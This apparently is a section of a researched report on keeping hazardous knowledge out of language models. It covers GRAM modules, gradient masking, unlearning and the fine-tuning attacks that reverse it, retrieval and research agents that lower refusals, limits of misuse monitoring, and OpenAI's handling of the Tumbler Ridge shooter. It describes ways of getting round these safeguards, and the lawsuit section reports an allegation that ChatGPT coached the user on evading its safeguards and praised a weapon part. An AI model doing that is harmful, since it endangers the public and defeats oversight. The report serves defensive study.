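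*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026) describes a way to get many such versions from a single training run. The researchers, most of whom work at the company AE Studio, collaborated with Anthropic. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), stores what the model learns about each sensitive field in a separate part of the model, which the developer can switch off or delete.

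### One module for each field

Each layer of a language model contains a large block of artificial neurons, units that each compute one number from the numbers they receive. For each sensitive field, GRAM adds a small group of neurons to this block in every layer. Together, the groups for one field make up that field's module. The main experiments used four fields: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code.

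If x is the input to a layer, G stands for the general neurons and M₁ to M₄ for that layer's share of the four modules, the layer computes

G(x) + s₁M₁(x) + s₂M₂(x) + s₃M₃(x) + s₄M₄(x)

Each s is 1 when its module is on and 0 when it is off. Four modules have 2⁴ = 16 possible on/off combinations, so one training run yields 16 versions of the model. Ten modules would yield 1,024. Filtering would require a separate training run for each version.

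The knowledge collects in the right module because GRAM restricts what each text can change. After each batch of text, a training program normally calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the prediction error, and then adjusts all the weights to reduce it. Researchers call the calculated values gradients. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the idea of letting the developer decide which weights each kind of text may change. When a GRAM model reads virology text, it uses both the general neurons and the virology module to predict the next token. The program then applies these rules:

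- Virology module: new weight = old weight − step size × gradient.
- General weights: the same adjustment with probability p, otherwise no change.
- Other modules: no change.

Anthropic's summary describes a simpler version, in which only the virology module learns from virology text. In the main experiments, however, p was 0.3 or 0.5, so the general weights also learned from 30% or 50% of that text. The general weights always learn from general text. During this training, the program sometimes switches on a random module as well, so that the model learns to handle general text whichever modules are on.

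### The three experiments

Roland and colleagues measured how well a model predicts text from a field by comparing it with an ordinary model trained on everything. If the ordinary model trained for 10,000 steps and had matched the tested model's error by step 6,000, the tested model's "compute ratio" is 0.6. A ratio of 1 means that the two models predict the field equally well, and removing a field from a model should lower its ratio for that field.

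The first experiment used a tiny model, with 26 million parameters, and 2 million computer-generated children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had modules. With a topic's module on, the model's ratio was 0.95, compared with 0.96 for models trained on filtered stories that included the topic. With the module off, the ratio was 0.77, compared with 0.78 for models that had never seen the topic. In one test, the researchers gave the model the start of a story in which a boy hears a whirring sound before dawn. With the alien module on, the model wrote that he found a small alien outside. With it off, the model wrote that he saw tiny robots working in the fields.

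The ratio was still 0.77 for a removed topic because stories about aliens consist mostly of the same words as other stories. The researchers also used the stories to test different values of p. When they never let the removable topics change the general weights, the ratio was 0.69 for removed topics and 0.88 for those they kept. When they always let them, the ratios rose to 0.89 and 1.04. A developer therefore has to give up some performance for better isolation.

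In the second experiment, the researchers trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens for each of the four sensitive fields. They tested it with every module off and with each module on by itself, and compared these five versions with five models trained separately on filtered data. GRAM did about as well as the filtered models on general text, on the fields it kept and on those it removed, and used a fifth of the training compute. Setting a module's switch between 0 and 1 gave the model part of the ability.

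LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a simpler method, did equally well in this comparison. It starts with a filtered model and adds a small set of fine-tuned weights for each field. But when the researchers switched on all the additions at once, the LoRA model got worse in every field, while GRAM's performance on virology held steady, and they don't yet know why. Being able to combine fields matters for a hospital that needs both virology and computer security, and without it the sixteen versions would be only theoretical.

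Removing virology probably also left some knowledge of it in the model. The virology text came from an archive of scientific papers, and Lisp is the only subject that the paper describes taking out of the general text. The general weights therefore probably learned some virology from educational web pages, as did the filtered models. In one GRAM model with 200 million parameters, the ratio for removed fields was still 0.69. Rathi and Radford's filtered model did far worse on medicine, probably in part because they searched the whole training text and used a larger model.

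In the third experiment, the researchers trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, but only one model of each kind at 2 and 5 billion. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size, and the gap between kept and removed fields widened as the models grew. The researchers suspect that small models spend most of their training learning how language works in general, which helps with every field, while larger ones also learn more about each specific field. Roland and colleagues also point out that, despite the wider gap, larger models were still better at the removed fields than smaller ones. A large model without its virology module may therefore help an attacker more than a small complete one.

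### How hard the researchers tried to restore it

To test whether the knowledge was really gone, the researchers fine-tuned each model on text from the removed fields. The knowledge was about as hard to restore with GRAM as with filtering. In the stories experiment, fine-tuning raised the ratio for removed topics from 0.77 to 0.86 with GRAM and from 0.78 to 0.87 with filtering.

In the larger experiments, the attack used about half a million tokens of text per field, roughly five books, repeated for up to 200 training passes. O'Brien and colleagues had attacked their filtered models with nearly 600 times as much text. Roland and colleagues describe their attacker as limited and expect that one with more text or computing power would recover some of the knowledge.

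Anthropic writes that getting past the protection became relatively harder as the models grew. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that part of this improvement comes from a relatively weaker attack. The attack always used half a million tokens, while larger models trained on more text. That equalled more than a fifth of the smallest model's training text on a field, but only about one part in 500 of the largest model's.

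### Text that nobody labelled

GRAM can route a text to the right module only if someone has labelled it, and the previous section showed how many documents a classifier can miss. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), an earlier project at Anthropic, addressed this problem by testing selective gradient masking. This method reserves a few of the model's existing neurons for the dangerous subject instead of adding new ones. Text that a classifier confidently marks as dangerous changes only the reserved part. When the text is clearly harmless, the program switches that part off, so the rest of the model learns to work without it. All other text trains the whole model in the usual way.

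The researchers trained a model on stories in English and Spanish, reserving one part of the model for Spanish so that they could delete it later. They deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled. When a fifth was unlabelled, those 144 million tokens trained the whole model. After the researchers deleted the reserved part, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. A filter that missed the same texts would have let the model learn from all 144 million tokens.

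This happens because the reserved neurons have already learned Spanish from the labelled stories. The model relies mainly on them when it reads an unlabelled Spanish story, so training adjusts them the most. Researchers call this absorption. Shilov and colleagues checked the explanation by measuring the gradients, and found that unlabelled Spanish text affected the reserved weights much more strongly than English text did.

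Spanish is an easy case because nearly every word of a Spanish story identifies the language. In a more realistic second test, the team tried to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on the English Wikipedia, where articles on medicine and chemistry also contain some biology. At the same level of general knowledge, masking removed more biology than filtering out the biology articles. Masking also removed more biology than a strict filter that took out medicine, chemistry and earth science as well, and it kept more knowledge of those neighbouring subjects. However, the model needed 5% to 6% more computing to reach the same general performance.

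GRAM showed the same advantage when Roland and colleagues hid half of the labels. The compute ratio for removed fields was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. But they hid the labels at random, whereas a real classifier misses documents that look unlike its examples, such as a forum post that describes a laboratory technique in everyday words. The module may fail to absorb these documents for the same reason, and the researchers list such errors as an open question.

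### Unlearning after training

Unlearning starts with a trained model, so it takes far less computation than training a new one. Some methods train the model to predict dangerous text badly. MaxEnt makes the model as uncertain as possible about the next token, and RMU scrambles its internal activations when it reads such text, much as circuit breaking does. Unlearned models can score close to random guessing on tests such as WMDP. A low score may mean that the knowledge is gone, or only that the model no longer shows it.

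In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether unlearning removes facts from a model's weights or only hides them. After unlearning a set of facts, they fine-tuned the model on some of them and asked it about the others. They chose facts that nobody could work out from one another, so if the model could now answer, the information must still have been in its weights. Fine-tuning recovered 88% of the accuracy that the model had before unlearning.

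The attacker may not need dangerous text to restore what a model has unlearned. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities of a model that had undergone RMU. Some knowledge can also be recovered without access to the weights. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) reports that changed questions and strategic prompts brought back information that had appeared to be gone in standard tests. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) gives the highest recovery rate as 84.3%.

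Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined the neurons of models made to unlearn cybersecurity in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They conclude that most of the methods "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it". A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives the figures. Some models scored little better than guessing on multiple-choice questions. The researchers then removed the answer letters and compared the probability each model assigned to the wording of each answer. Of 23 models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning.

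The researchers found that the methods hide answers in two ways. Some disrupt the model's calculations whenever it processes text about cybersecurity. Others let the answer form in the middle layers and suppress it shortly before the output. In several models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some of the right answers rank first again. An attacker who has only the unlearned model doesn't know that earlier state, but could fine-tune the model instead.

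Better methods of removing knowledge may withstand fine-tuning for longer. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that the usual methods mainly change the strongest patterns in a model's internal activity, and that fine-tuning easily reverses these changes. A method that also changed the weaker patterns left the model with clearly lower cybersecurity scores than the usual methods did after fine-tuning meant to restore the knowledge.

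### Keeping the knowledge behind a marker

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), researchers at the Korean internet company NAVER, argue in *Mark, Don't Erase* that a developer should keep dangerous knowledge in the model and control when the model uses it. In their method, Token Inoculation, they further train an existing model on biology papers, with a special marker before every sentence that a scoring program rates as hazardous. They then fine-tune the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and refuse them when it is absent.

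The public uses the model without the marker, which the company's software controls. Typing the marker into a question made the model refuse slightly more often. In principle, the company could insert the marker for vetted users.

In a model with 14 billion parameters, Token Inoculation lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 79.2% to 17.9%, which is worse than guessing because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. The average score on general knowledge, biology and virology fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. Training on the refusals alone lowered that average to 47.9%, because the model began to refuse harmless questions too. The model trained only on refusals declined 97 of 166 ordinary virology questions, compared with 33, or about one in five, under Token Inoculation.

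Lee and colleagues think that a model refuses more precisely when it knows what the dangerous answer would be. To test this, they varied how many of the marked answers in the training data were correct. Models that kept more hazardous knowledge were better at distinguishing hazardous questions from harmless ones, though the correlation was moderate (0.54). This is consistent with Rathi and Radford's filtered models, which refused imprecisely.

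Refusing also reveals less usable information than answering wrongly. When the researchers asked for written answers, the model unlearned with RMU hardly ever refused and was usually wrong, but 13.8% of its answers to hazardous questions still contained details that someone could act on. The share was 6.9% with Token Inoculation and 45.0% in the original model.

### If an attacker has the weights

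These differences between the methods matter less once someone can download or steal the model. The risk then depends on how much dangerous knowledge the weights still contain and how easily fine-tuning can recover it.

| Method | Dangerous knowledge in the weights | Recovery by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | Mostly still there but hidden | Usually fast; RMU failed after 13 million tokens of biology |
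| Selective gradient masking, reserved part deleted | Mostly gone | Complete after 92 million tokens of biology |
| GRAM, modules deleted | Mostly gone | About the same as with filtering, after half a million tokens per field |
| Token Inoculation | Kept on purpose | Not tested |

The two biology figures are comparable because they come from the same experiment by Shilov and colleagues. Undoing the strict filter took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning. That is about two thirds of the biology text the model would have been trained on without the filter, so the attacker had to teach it much of the subject again. But the text came from Wikipedia, which anyone can download, and fine-tuning such a small model is cheap.

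Token Inoculation offers the least protection against an attacker who has the model's weights. Lee and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't have them, and write that an open-weight release would need additional defences. Whoever runs the model also controls the software that inserts the marker.

GRAM and selective gradient masking prevent misuse of stolen or published weights only if the developer deletes the dangerous part before the weights leave its control. A company that serves both the public and vetted laboratories from one GRAM model has to keep every module on its servers. A thief who copies the complete model can simply switch the modules on, so the company must guard it as carefully as any other model. Switching a module off still protects against ordinary users better than refusal training does, because no jailbreak can reach knowledge in a module that isn't running. A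 developer can also publish the weights without the modules and offer the complete model only to vetted users.

### From small experiments to real models

Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any of its Claude models and isn't sure it ever will. The largest GRAM model had 5 billion parameters and could only continue a text. To make it useful, a developer would have to train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether this would strengthen or weaken the separation between modules. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Cloud (2026) reports using gradient routing at this later stage to confine a model's habit of cheating on tasks to removable weights, in models of up to 8 billion parameters. This is only mildly encouraging, because a habit of cheating is different from knowledge of virology.

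The experiments on GRAM and selective gradient masking also measured how well a model predicts text, which is very different from measuring uplift. A model that predicts virology papers badly may still be able to explain why a cell culture is dying, because that takes mostly general biology. Measuring uplift would require testing models with and without the module on practical tasks, and at 5 billion parameters even the complete model might be too weak for the results to be informative.

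Someone also has to decide where each field begins and ends. A hospital's report on a poisoned patient, for example, could go into a toxicology module. A vetted emergency department could then use that knowledge, which it couldn't do if the report had been filtered out of the training data, but a village doctor using the public version would lose it. Some abilities, such as combining public facts into an attack plan, don't belong to any one field, so a developer can't confine them to a module.

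Like filtering, GRAM is of little use against text that the user supplies. When Roland and colleagues posted their work on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked whether removal would still be useful once models can learn continually and work out what is missing. Someone replied that it would, because the user would have to supply a great deal of text, which the developer of a closed model could monitor. That argument doesn't apply to open-weight models.

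## Giving a model a search tool

Even if a developer keeps virology out of a model's training data, or deletes the module that holds it, a user can still connect the model to a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues tested a simple version of this on their filtered models. They took 1,000 abstracts from the biology papers they had used to build their word list and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. They asked for questions that experts would know the answer to and that non-experts would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The models answered each question without the abstract ("closed book") and with it ("open book").

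The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of dangerous text, stopped models from answering correctly even when the prompt contained the answer. But no defense worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstract. Ordinary users of a closed model usually can't fine-tune it, so filtering and circuit breaking together might work there, though a model that can't read a virology abstract would be of little use to virologists.

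The test measured how well models read an abstract they were given. They didn't have to find it, choose it from a page of results or notice that another paper contradicted it. A model that has learned no virology may not produce useful search terms, so the test doesn't show how far a filtered model would get on a whole project with a search engine.

### Retrieval and refusals

Retrieval gives a model more knowledge, and it also seems to make the model refuse less. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared five small models with and without retrieval. One version of each model could search Wikipedia, and others could search the open web. For the four open-weight models, the researchers also tested "uncensored" copies, which other people had edited to remove refusals. The table shows how often the models refused unsafe requests on subjects such as violence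 and fraud. The web column is for one of the two web tools they tried.

| Model | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Open web | Uncensored, no retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 96% | 68% | 55% | 6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 98% | 86% | 88% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 98% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 81% | 79% | 47% |
| GPT-4o mini | 96% | 85% | 89% | Not tested |

Yu and colleagues write that models with retrieval often behave less safely than uncensored models without it, but this is mainly true of their questions about social bias. On the unsafe requests in the table, the uncensored copy always refused least. The one exception came in a further test, where the Llama model refused 68% of the requests when it used a search method that matches passages by meaning, compared with 78% for its uncensored copy.

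A model that doesn't refuse may still give a harmless answer. The researchers had another model grade the answers from 1 to 5, where 5 is the safest. With web access, GPT-4o mini's average score fell only from 4.93 to 4.73, while Qwen's fell from 4.91 to 4.14. The drop in refusals therefore overstates the increase in harm, at least for GPT-4o mini.

A single retrieved document caused most of the change. Letting the Llama model search four times and read ten documents each time, or giving it a more accurate search, made little further difference. Yu and colleagues suggest that the retrieved text leads the model to treat the request as a summarising job, or that the instruction to search and answer outweighs its safety training. Their experiment introduced both together, so it can't separate the two explanations. A reminder to consider ethics helped some models. With Wikipedia, Llama went from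 86% back up to 97%, but GPT-4o mini dropped from 85% to 76%.

Retrieval reduced refusals less in larger models. The smallest Gemma model, with 1 billion parameters, refused 99% of the requests without retrieval and 68% with Wikipedia. The largest, with 27 billion, refused 100% and 94%. Yu and colleagues stress that a gap remains at every size, though it shrank from 31 points in the smallest model to 6 in the largest. On a set of harmful website tasks it shrank proportionally less, from 58 points to 21. OpenAI's Operator, a commercial agent that had many tools and chose its own steps, also refused less often than a model without tools, at 79% of the unsafe requests compared with 97%.

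*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect using only a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. On one set of 313 harmful requests, the safest model tested gave harmful answers 1.9% of the time by itself and 11.2% of the time as a search agent. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters gave harmful answers 8.8% of the time without the tool, 7.9% when it could choose whether to search, and 17.3% when the software always fetched documents.

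Training a model to search better can also make it less safe. After Zhan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent solely to answer factual questions correctly, its rate of harmful answers on the same set rose from 27.3% to 36.3%, and it searched more often.

### Agents that do the research themselves

A research agent, or "deep research" system, takes a question, plans a series of searches, reads the results and writes a report. GAO's investigators spent hours getting chatbots to combine public facts into a plan, whereas a research agent is designed to combine facts.

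*SciHazard* (2026) tested 31 systems on hazardous scientific requests. OpenAI's o3 refused 82.2% of them as a plain model and 45.0% as a research agent, and its average harm score rose from 0.597 to 1.601. If refusals score zero, o3's answers averaged about 3.4 as a plain model and 2.9 as an agent, so the rise in its overall average would come entirely from answering more often. An open-source agent built on the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had the highest harm score. It refused 12.1% of requests, compared with 53.7% for the plain model.

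*Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025) reports that the content also becomes more harmful, because agents write detailed, structured reports with specific technical information. The paper also found that giving a model the role of researcher weakened the signs in its internal activity that it recognised a request as one to refuse. Dividing the work into steps then left too little harm in any single step to trigger a refusal.

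Models have trouble recognising a harmful purpose that nobody states outright. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) compared harmful requests that appeared word for word in a text with requests that the model had to piece together from different parts of it. With no other text around the requests, models responded safely to 100% of the stated ones but only 55% of those they had to piece together. In a text of about 64,000 tokens, the figures were 95% and 42%. A research agent halfway through a task faces a similar problem, because it has a long collection of notes and no single sentence in them reveals the purpose.

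The software around a model can also matter as much as the model. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 in several programs that scientists use to run research agents. The plain model complied with 2% of openly harmful requests. In three of the programs, it complied with 20%, 24% and 72% of the same requests. Some combinations of program and model left compliance unchanged or lowered it. A company that tests its model only as a chatbot would miss this effect, and the people who write the research software may never test for it.

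These rates count what the systems wrote, not whether a beginner could carry it out.

### Facts that no document states

A model may not need to find a dangerous fact if it can infer the fact from harmless ones. In the best-known test, *Connecting the Dots* gave five large cities code names such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements of how far, and in what direction, each one lay from cities the model knew. No single statement identifies a city, but several can be combined to locate it. One distance places the unknown city somewhere on a circle around a known one. A second circle normally crosses the first at two points, and a third passes through only one of them.

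The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that a near neighbour couldn't reveal the answer, and slightly altered the distances so that the model couldn't match them to memorised figures. The model then named the city correctly 56% of the time. It could also often pick the local food from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt and allowed no written reasoning, GPT-3.5 essentially failed, so it had probably worked out the cities during training.

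If a developer removes every document that states a dangerous fact but leaves in hundreds of laboratory procedures that imply it, the city experiment suggests that a model could in principle still work out the fact. But the experiment used about 5,000 statements pointing to each city, and real hints would be fewer and mixed with unrelated text. The model had also already learned about Paris and only had to connect it with a code name. Another test, closer to acquiring new knowledge, gave models only the inputs and outputs of simple calculations. The models could often state the rule, even an unusual one such as "add 883", but struggled with more complicated rules. The researchers concluded in 2024 that models of the time were unlikely to piece together dangerous knowledge in this way.

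Newer models are better at a related skill, combining facts without writing down intermediate steps. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, a 2025 blog post by Ryan Greenblatt, tested many questions like this. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-step questions and 3.9% of the three-step ones right. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% and 34%, although Greenblatt couldn't fully rule out hidden reasoning. No model did much better than chance on four-step questions.

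The models knew these facts well from pretraining. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) taught models invented facts by fine-tuning and found that they couldn't combine two of them but could combine one with a fact they already knew. If this still holds, a fact that gets past a filter is more dangerous when the model already knows the facts it can be combined with.

In ordinary use, a model can write out its reasoning and search for missing facts. This makes combining facts far easier, and the model can find out more than it could from memory alone. It also leaves a record of queries and notes that a developer can check. *Out-of-Context Abduction* points out that fairly simple classifiers can monitor reasoning written as text, while current methods can hardly detect reasoning that happens inside the network.

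### A result from the laboratory

Some knowledge isn't in any document because nobody has done the experiment yet. In 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation, used a system of language models called Robin to look for treatments for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin searched the literature and suggested helping certain cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris. It proposed drugs to try, people tested them on cells in a laboratory but not on patients, and Robin analysed the results and suggested the next round of tests. One of the drugs that worked in the cells was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribed for glaucoma.

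Robin needed people to run its experiments in a laboratory, and those people could see what it proposed to test. An attacker using a similar system would need the same kind of help, or enough skill and equipment to run the experiments alone. As laboratories automate more of the work, fewer people will see each request, so the companies that run automated laboratories will have to check the experiments that customers' AI systems order.

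### Could the user just search?

In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues themselves raised the objection that if a search tool can find the dangerous information, a person can use the tool directly, so the model adds little. This is true of their own test by design, because they had asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the abstract. O'Brien has since changed his mind about the objection.

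The objection assumes that the person can find the right page and understand it. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) notes that expert virologists did badly on the Virology Capabilities Test even with internet access. If experts can't find the answers, beginners presumably can't either, although the test's strict marking makes the experts look worse than they are. If the answers are hard to find online, a filtered model with a search engine will also have trouble finding them, which weakens the case for worrying about search tools. Models that do well on the test probably rely largely on knowledge from training, which filtering removes.

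In the biology uplift trials, models helped beginners more than the internet alone did, at least on written questions, but those models hadn't been filtered. Nobody appears to have compared beginners using only a search engine with beginners using a filtered model that can search. If the second group did no better, the objection would be right about filtered models, and developers could worry less about connecting them to the web.

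Someone with only a search engine also has to do all the reading himself. A research agent can go through forty pages in minutes, even if half of them are in a language he can't read, and point out which ones contradict each other.

### Controls on search

Whoever runs the search tool can limit the sources it reaches. This limits what a model can learn, but it doesn't restore refusals. Yu and colleagues found that models restricted to Wikipedia refused about as rarely as those that could search the whole web, and Zhan and colleagues got harmful answers using an old copy of Wikipedia as the source. A short list of approved sources may still be useful with a filtered model, which would have nowhere else to get the missing facts.

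Zhan and colleagues compared several other controls on the Qwen agent that gave harmful answers to 36.3% of requests. Removing unsafe pages from the search results lowered this only to 35.2%, and blocking unsafe queries lowered it to 31.1%. Wikipedia probably has few pages that a filter would remove, and the model could answer many of the requests from memory. Filtering pages might do more on the open web, or with a model that depends on the pages for its knowledge.

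Training the agent worked much better. The researchers rewarded it for safe and helpful answers, with a small extra reward for each safe query and a penalty for each unsafe one. Harmful answers fell to 0.2%, while accuracy on trivia questions stayed at 54.9%. Without the reward for queries, the rate of harmful answers was 5.8%. Much of the improvement may come from searching less, since the trained agent ran searches for 4.9% of the harmful requests instead of 68.6%. A smaller model improved less, with harmful answers falling from 63.5% to 15.0%. The researchers tested usefulness with general knowledge questions, so they don't know how the training would affect a toxicologist who asks about poisons for her work.

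*Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) proposes checking a research agent at four points: the user's request, the agent's plan, the sources it finds and the final report. Checking the plan is sensible because it shows what the agent will search for before it has found anything. The check on sources mainly assesses their credibility, which protects against misinformation more than misuse, since a good virology paper would pass even if its contents could be misused.

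A developer can also judge the whole task instead of each query. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) gives the example of people who use a false identity to get a remote job. They ask for a cover letter and then for help with interview questions, and each request is innocent by itself. The paper argues that a monitor has to connect requests across conversations and accounts. To do that, companies must keep and compare records of what people ask, which reduces innocent users' privacy somewhat. The monitoring still fails when someone divides the work between companies, as Boko Haram's units could.

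*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) provides a test for such monitors, made up of 582 harmful sequences of requests and 583 harmless ones. A harder version mixes harmless requests in with the harmful ones. In many harmful sequences, the agent does something clearly harmful several requests before the one the test marks as the point of harm, so a monitor that responds only to obvious signs of harm may be too late.

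Half of the sequences in this test are harmful, but real misuse is rare. Suppose ten out of a million tasks are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will catch nine harmful tasks and flag about 10,000 harmless ones. The company could have staff or a stronger model review the flagged tasks, but it couldn't simply close the account behind each one.

Filtered models can still use dangerous knowledge when someone supplies it, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could connect a filtered model to a database of dual-use papers for trusted users only. The company could record who looked up what, and could update the database without retraining the model. The suggestion is untested. It would protect little if other users could find the same papers through ordinary search or paste them into the conversation, so it makes most sense for material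 that isn't already public.

All of these controls except training work only if someone other than the user runs the search tool. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can connect it to any search engine or to a folder of papers on their own computer, and fine-tuning can undo the safety training.

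## The Tumbler Ridge attacker's ChatGPT account

A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how people use it, whatever information the model can provide. In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. Staff reviewed her conversations and closed the account but didn't tell the police.

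On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school and shot herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). About two dozen other people survived with injuries.

### What OpenAI has confirmed

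Canadian ministers met OpenAI two weeks after the shooting. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, said afterwards that they were disappointed to hear of no substantial new safety measures, according to Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). Two days later he received a letter with the company's account of the case. In it, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explains that human reviewers found that the user had broken the rules but saw no "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold for referring her to the police.

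Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI has a system that is supposed to detect banned users who return, but it did not detect her. The company found the second account only after her name became public, and then reported it to the police.

The letter also describes new referral rules. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, and reviewers can refer a user who hasn't mentioned a target, a means and a time. O'Leary writes that OpenAI would refer the account under these rules if the company discovered it today. This is a large concession, because OpenAI had already seen the conversations in June 2025 and only its rules have changed.

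The letter says that work on the new criteria began "several months ago", which may mean before the shooting. If so, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already closed for violence, and might have found the attacker's in time. The letter doesn't say whether anyone considered this. OpenAI also promises direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular reviews of how readily its automated system flags a conversation.

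In the spring OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. In court, the company denies that the law required it to alert them.

### What the plaintiffs allege

Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in a US court in April. On 2 September, thirty more people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed complaints. The province and the local school board sued later that month. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) quotes the province's premier blaming the company for walking away from mediation.

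The plaintiffs say that OpenAI's investigators judged the conversations a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police. The September complaints add that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) quotes one complaint as saying that the team's head, Chris Lehane, or someone under him made the decision and that Altman ratified it. The complaint makes this claim "on information and belief", which means the plaintiffs think it is true but can't yet prove it.

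Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved and said that the investigators report to Kwon himself. He also denied that public relations played any part. The statement Bond quotes doesn't address whether some reviewers wanted to call the police. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026), a memo to ministers written two weeks after the shooting, says that employees debated a referral and that company leaders decided the case fell below the threshold.

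The remedy depends on which account is right. If the investigators recognised the threat and someone overruled them, monitoring worked and the company needs to change who makes the final decision. If they read the conversations carefully and saw no credible threat, the company needs a lower threshold or better reviewers, and making the investigators independent of the public relations staff wouldn't have helped.

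The two sides also disagree about how the chatbot behaved. The US magazine Mother Jones reported in the autumn that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar on getting round its safeguards, praised an ammunition device she made with a 3D printer and suggested improvements. OpenAI says the plaintiffs quote the conversations selectively. The company counts more than 1,800 refusals and more than 500 suggestions that she seek professional help, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese report on its court filing.

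OpenAI offers these numbers as evidence that its safeguards worked. But its systems also found something wrong with one person's requests 1,800 times. Some of those requests may have had nothing to do with violence, but probably few users have such a record, and a monitor that counted refusals would have flagged her. Little can be learned from the total about the answers she did get, as with the 300 prompts that one company reviewed after GAO's test.

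On 3 December the judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, rejected OpenAI's request to keep all the chat logs sealed. She ordered their release on 8 December, except for conversations containing tactical advice or guidance on making weapons. The logs are themselves dual-use knowledge, because the public can learn from them how a chatbot treated a disturbed teenager, but another attacker could also learn from the chatbot's answers.

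### From a flag to a police report

In this kind of monitoring, a classifier flags conversations that suggest violence, and a person reviews them. The company may then ban the user, and in the most serious cases it refers the user to the police. The classifier is used to alert reviewers to a user, not to block answers.

Monitoring what users write can reveal that someone intends harm, even if they need no dangerous knowledge from the model. Removing virology or explosives from the training text does nothing about a user who describes shooting people, because writing about that takes no special knowledge.

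Monitoring can also find attackers who fail. Anthropic disclosed a missile project by users in Yemen, which it presumably noticed through their conversations. A technical project like theirs takes many questions and leaves a long record, whereas a person who already has a gun may not need to ask anything.

A ban on its own is the weakest of the four steps. The user can regain access by opening another account, and the company loses sight of what the user is planning. After June 2025 OpenAI knew less about Van Rootselaar than before, although she was still using its product. It could have kept watching her by leaving the account open, but it would then have been knowingly serving someone it suspected. Only a referral passes the warning to people who can visit the user, talk to the family and check whether there are guns in the house.

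### How many flagged people are innocent

False alarms outnumber real ones here, just as they do when a company monitors an agent's tasks, but here a false alarm might lead someone to report an innocent person to the police. As an invented example, suppose a chatbot has one billion users and one in a million is planning an attack. The detector catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Human reviewers then recognise 90% of the flagged planners and mistakenly report 1% of the flagged innocent people.

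| | Planning violence | Innocent |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 |
| Flagged by the detector | 900 | about 1,000,000 |
| Reported to the police after review | 810 | about 10,000 |

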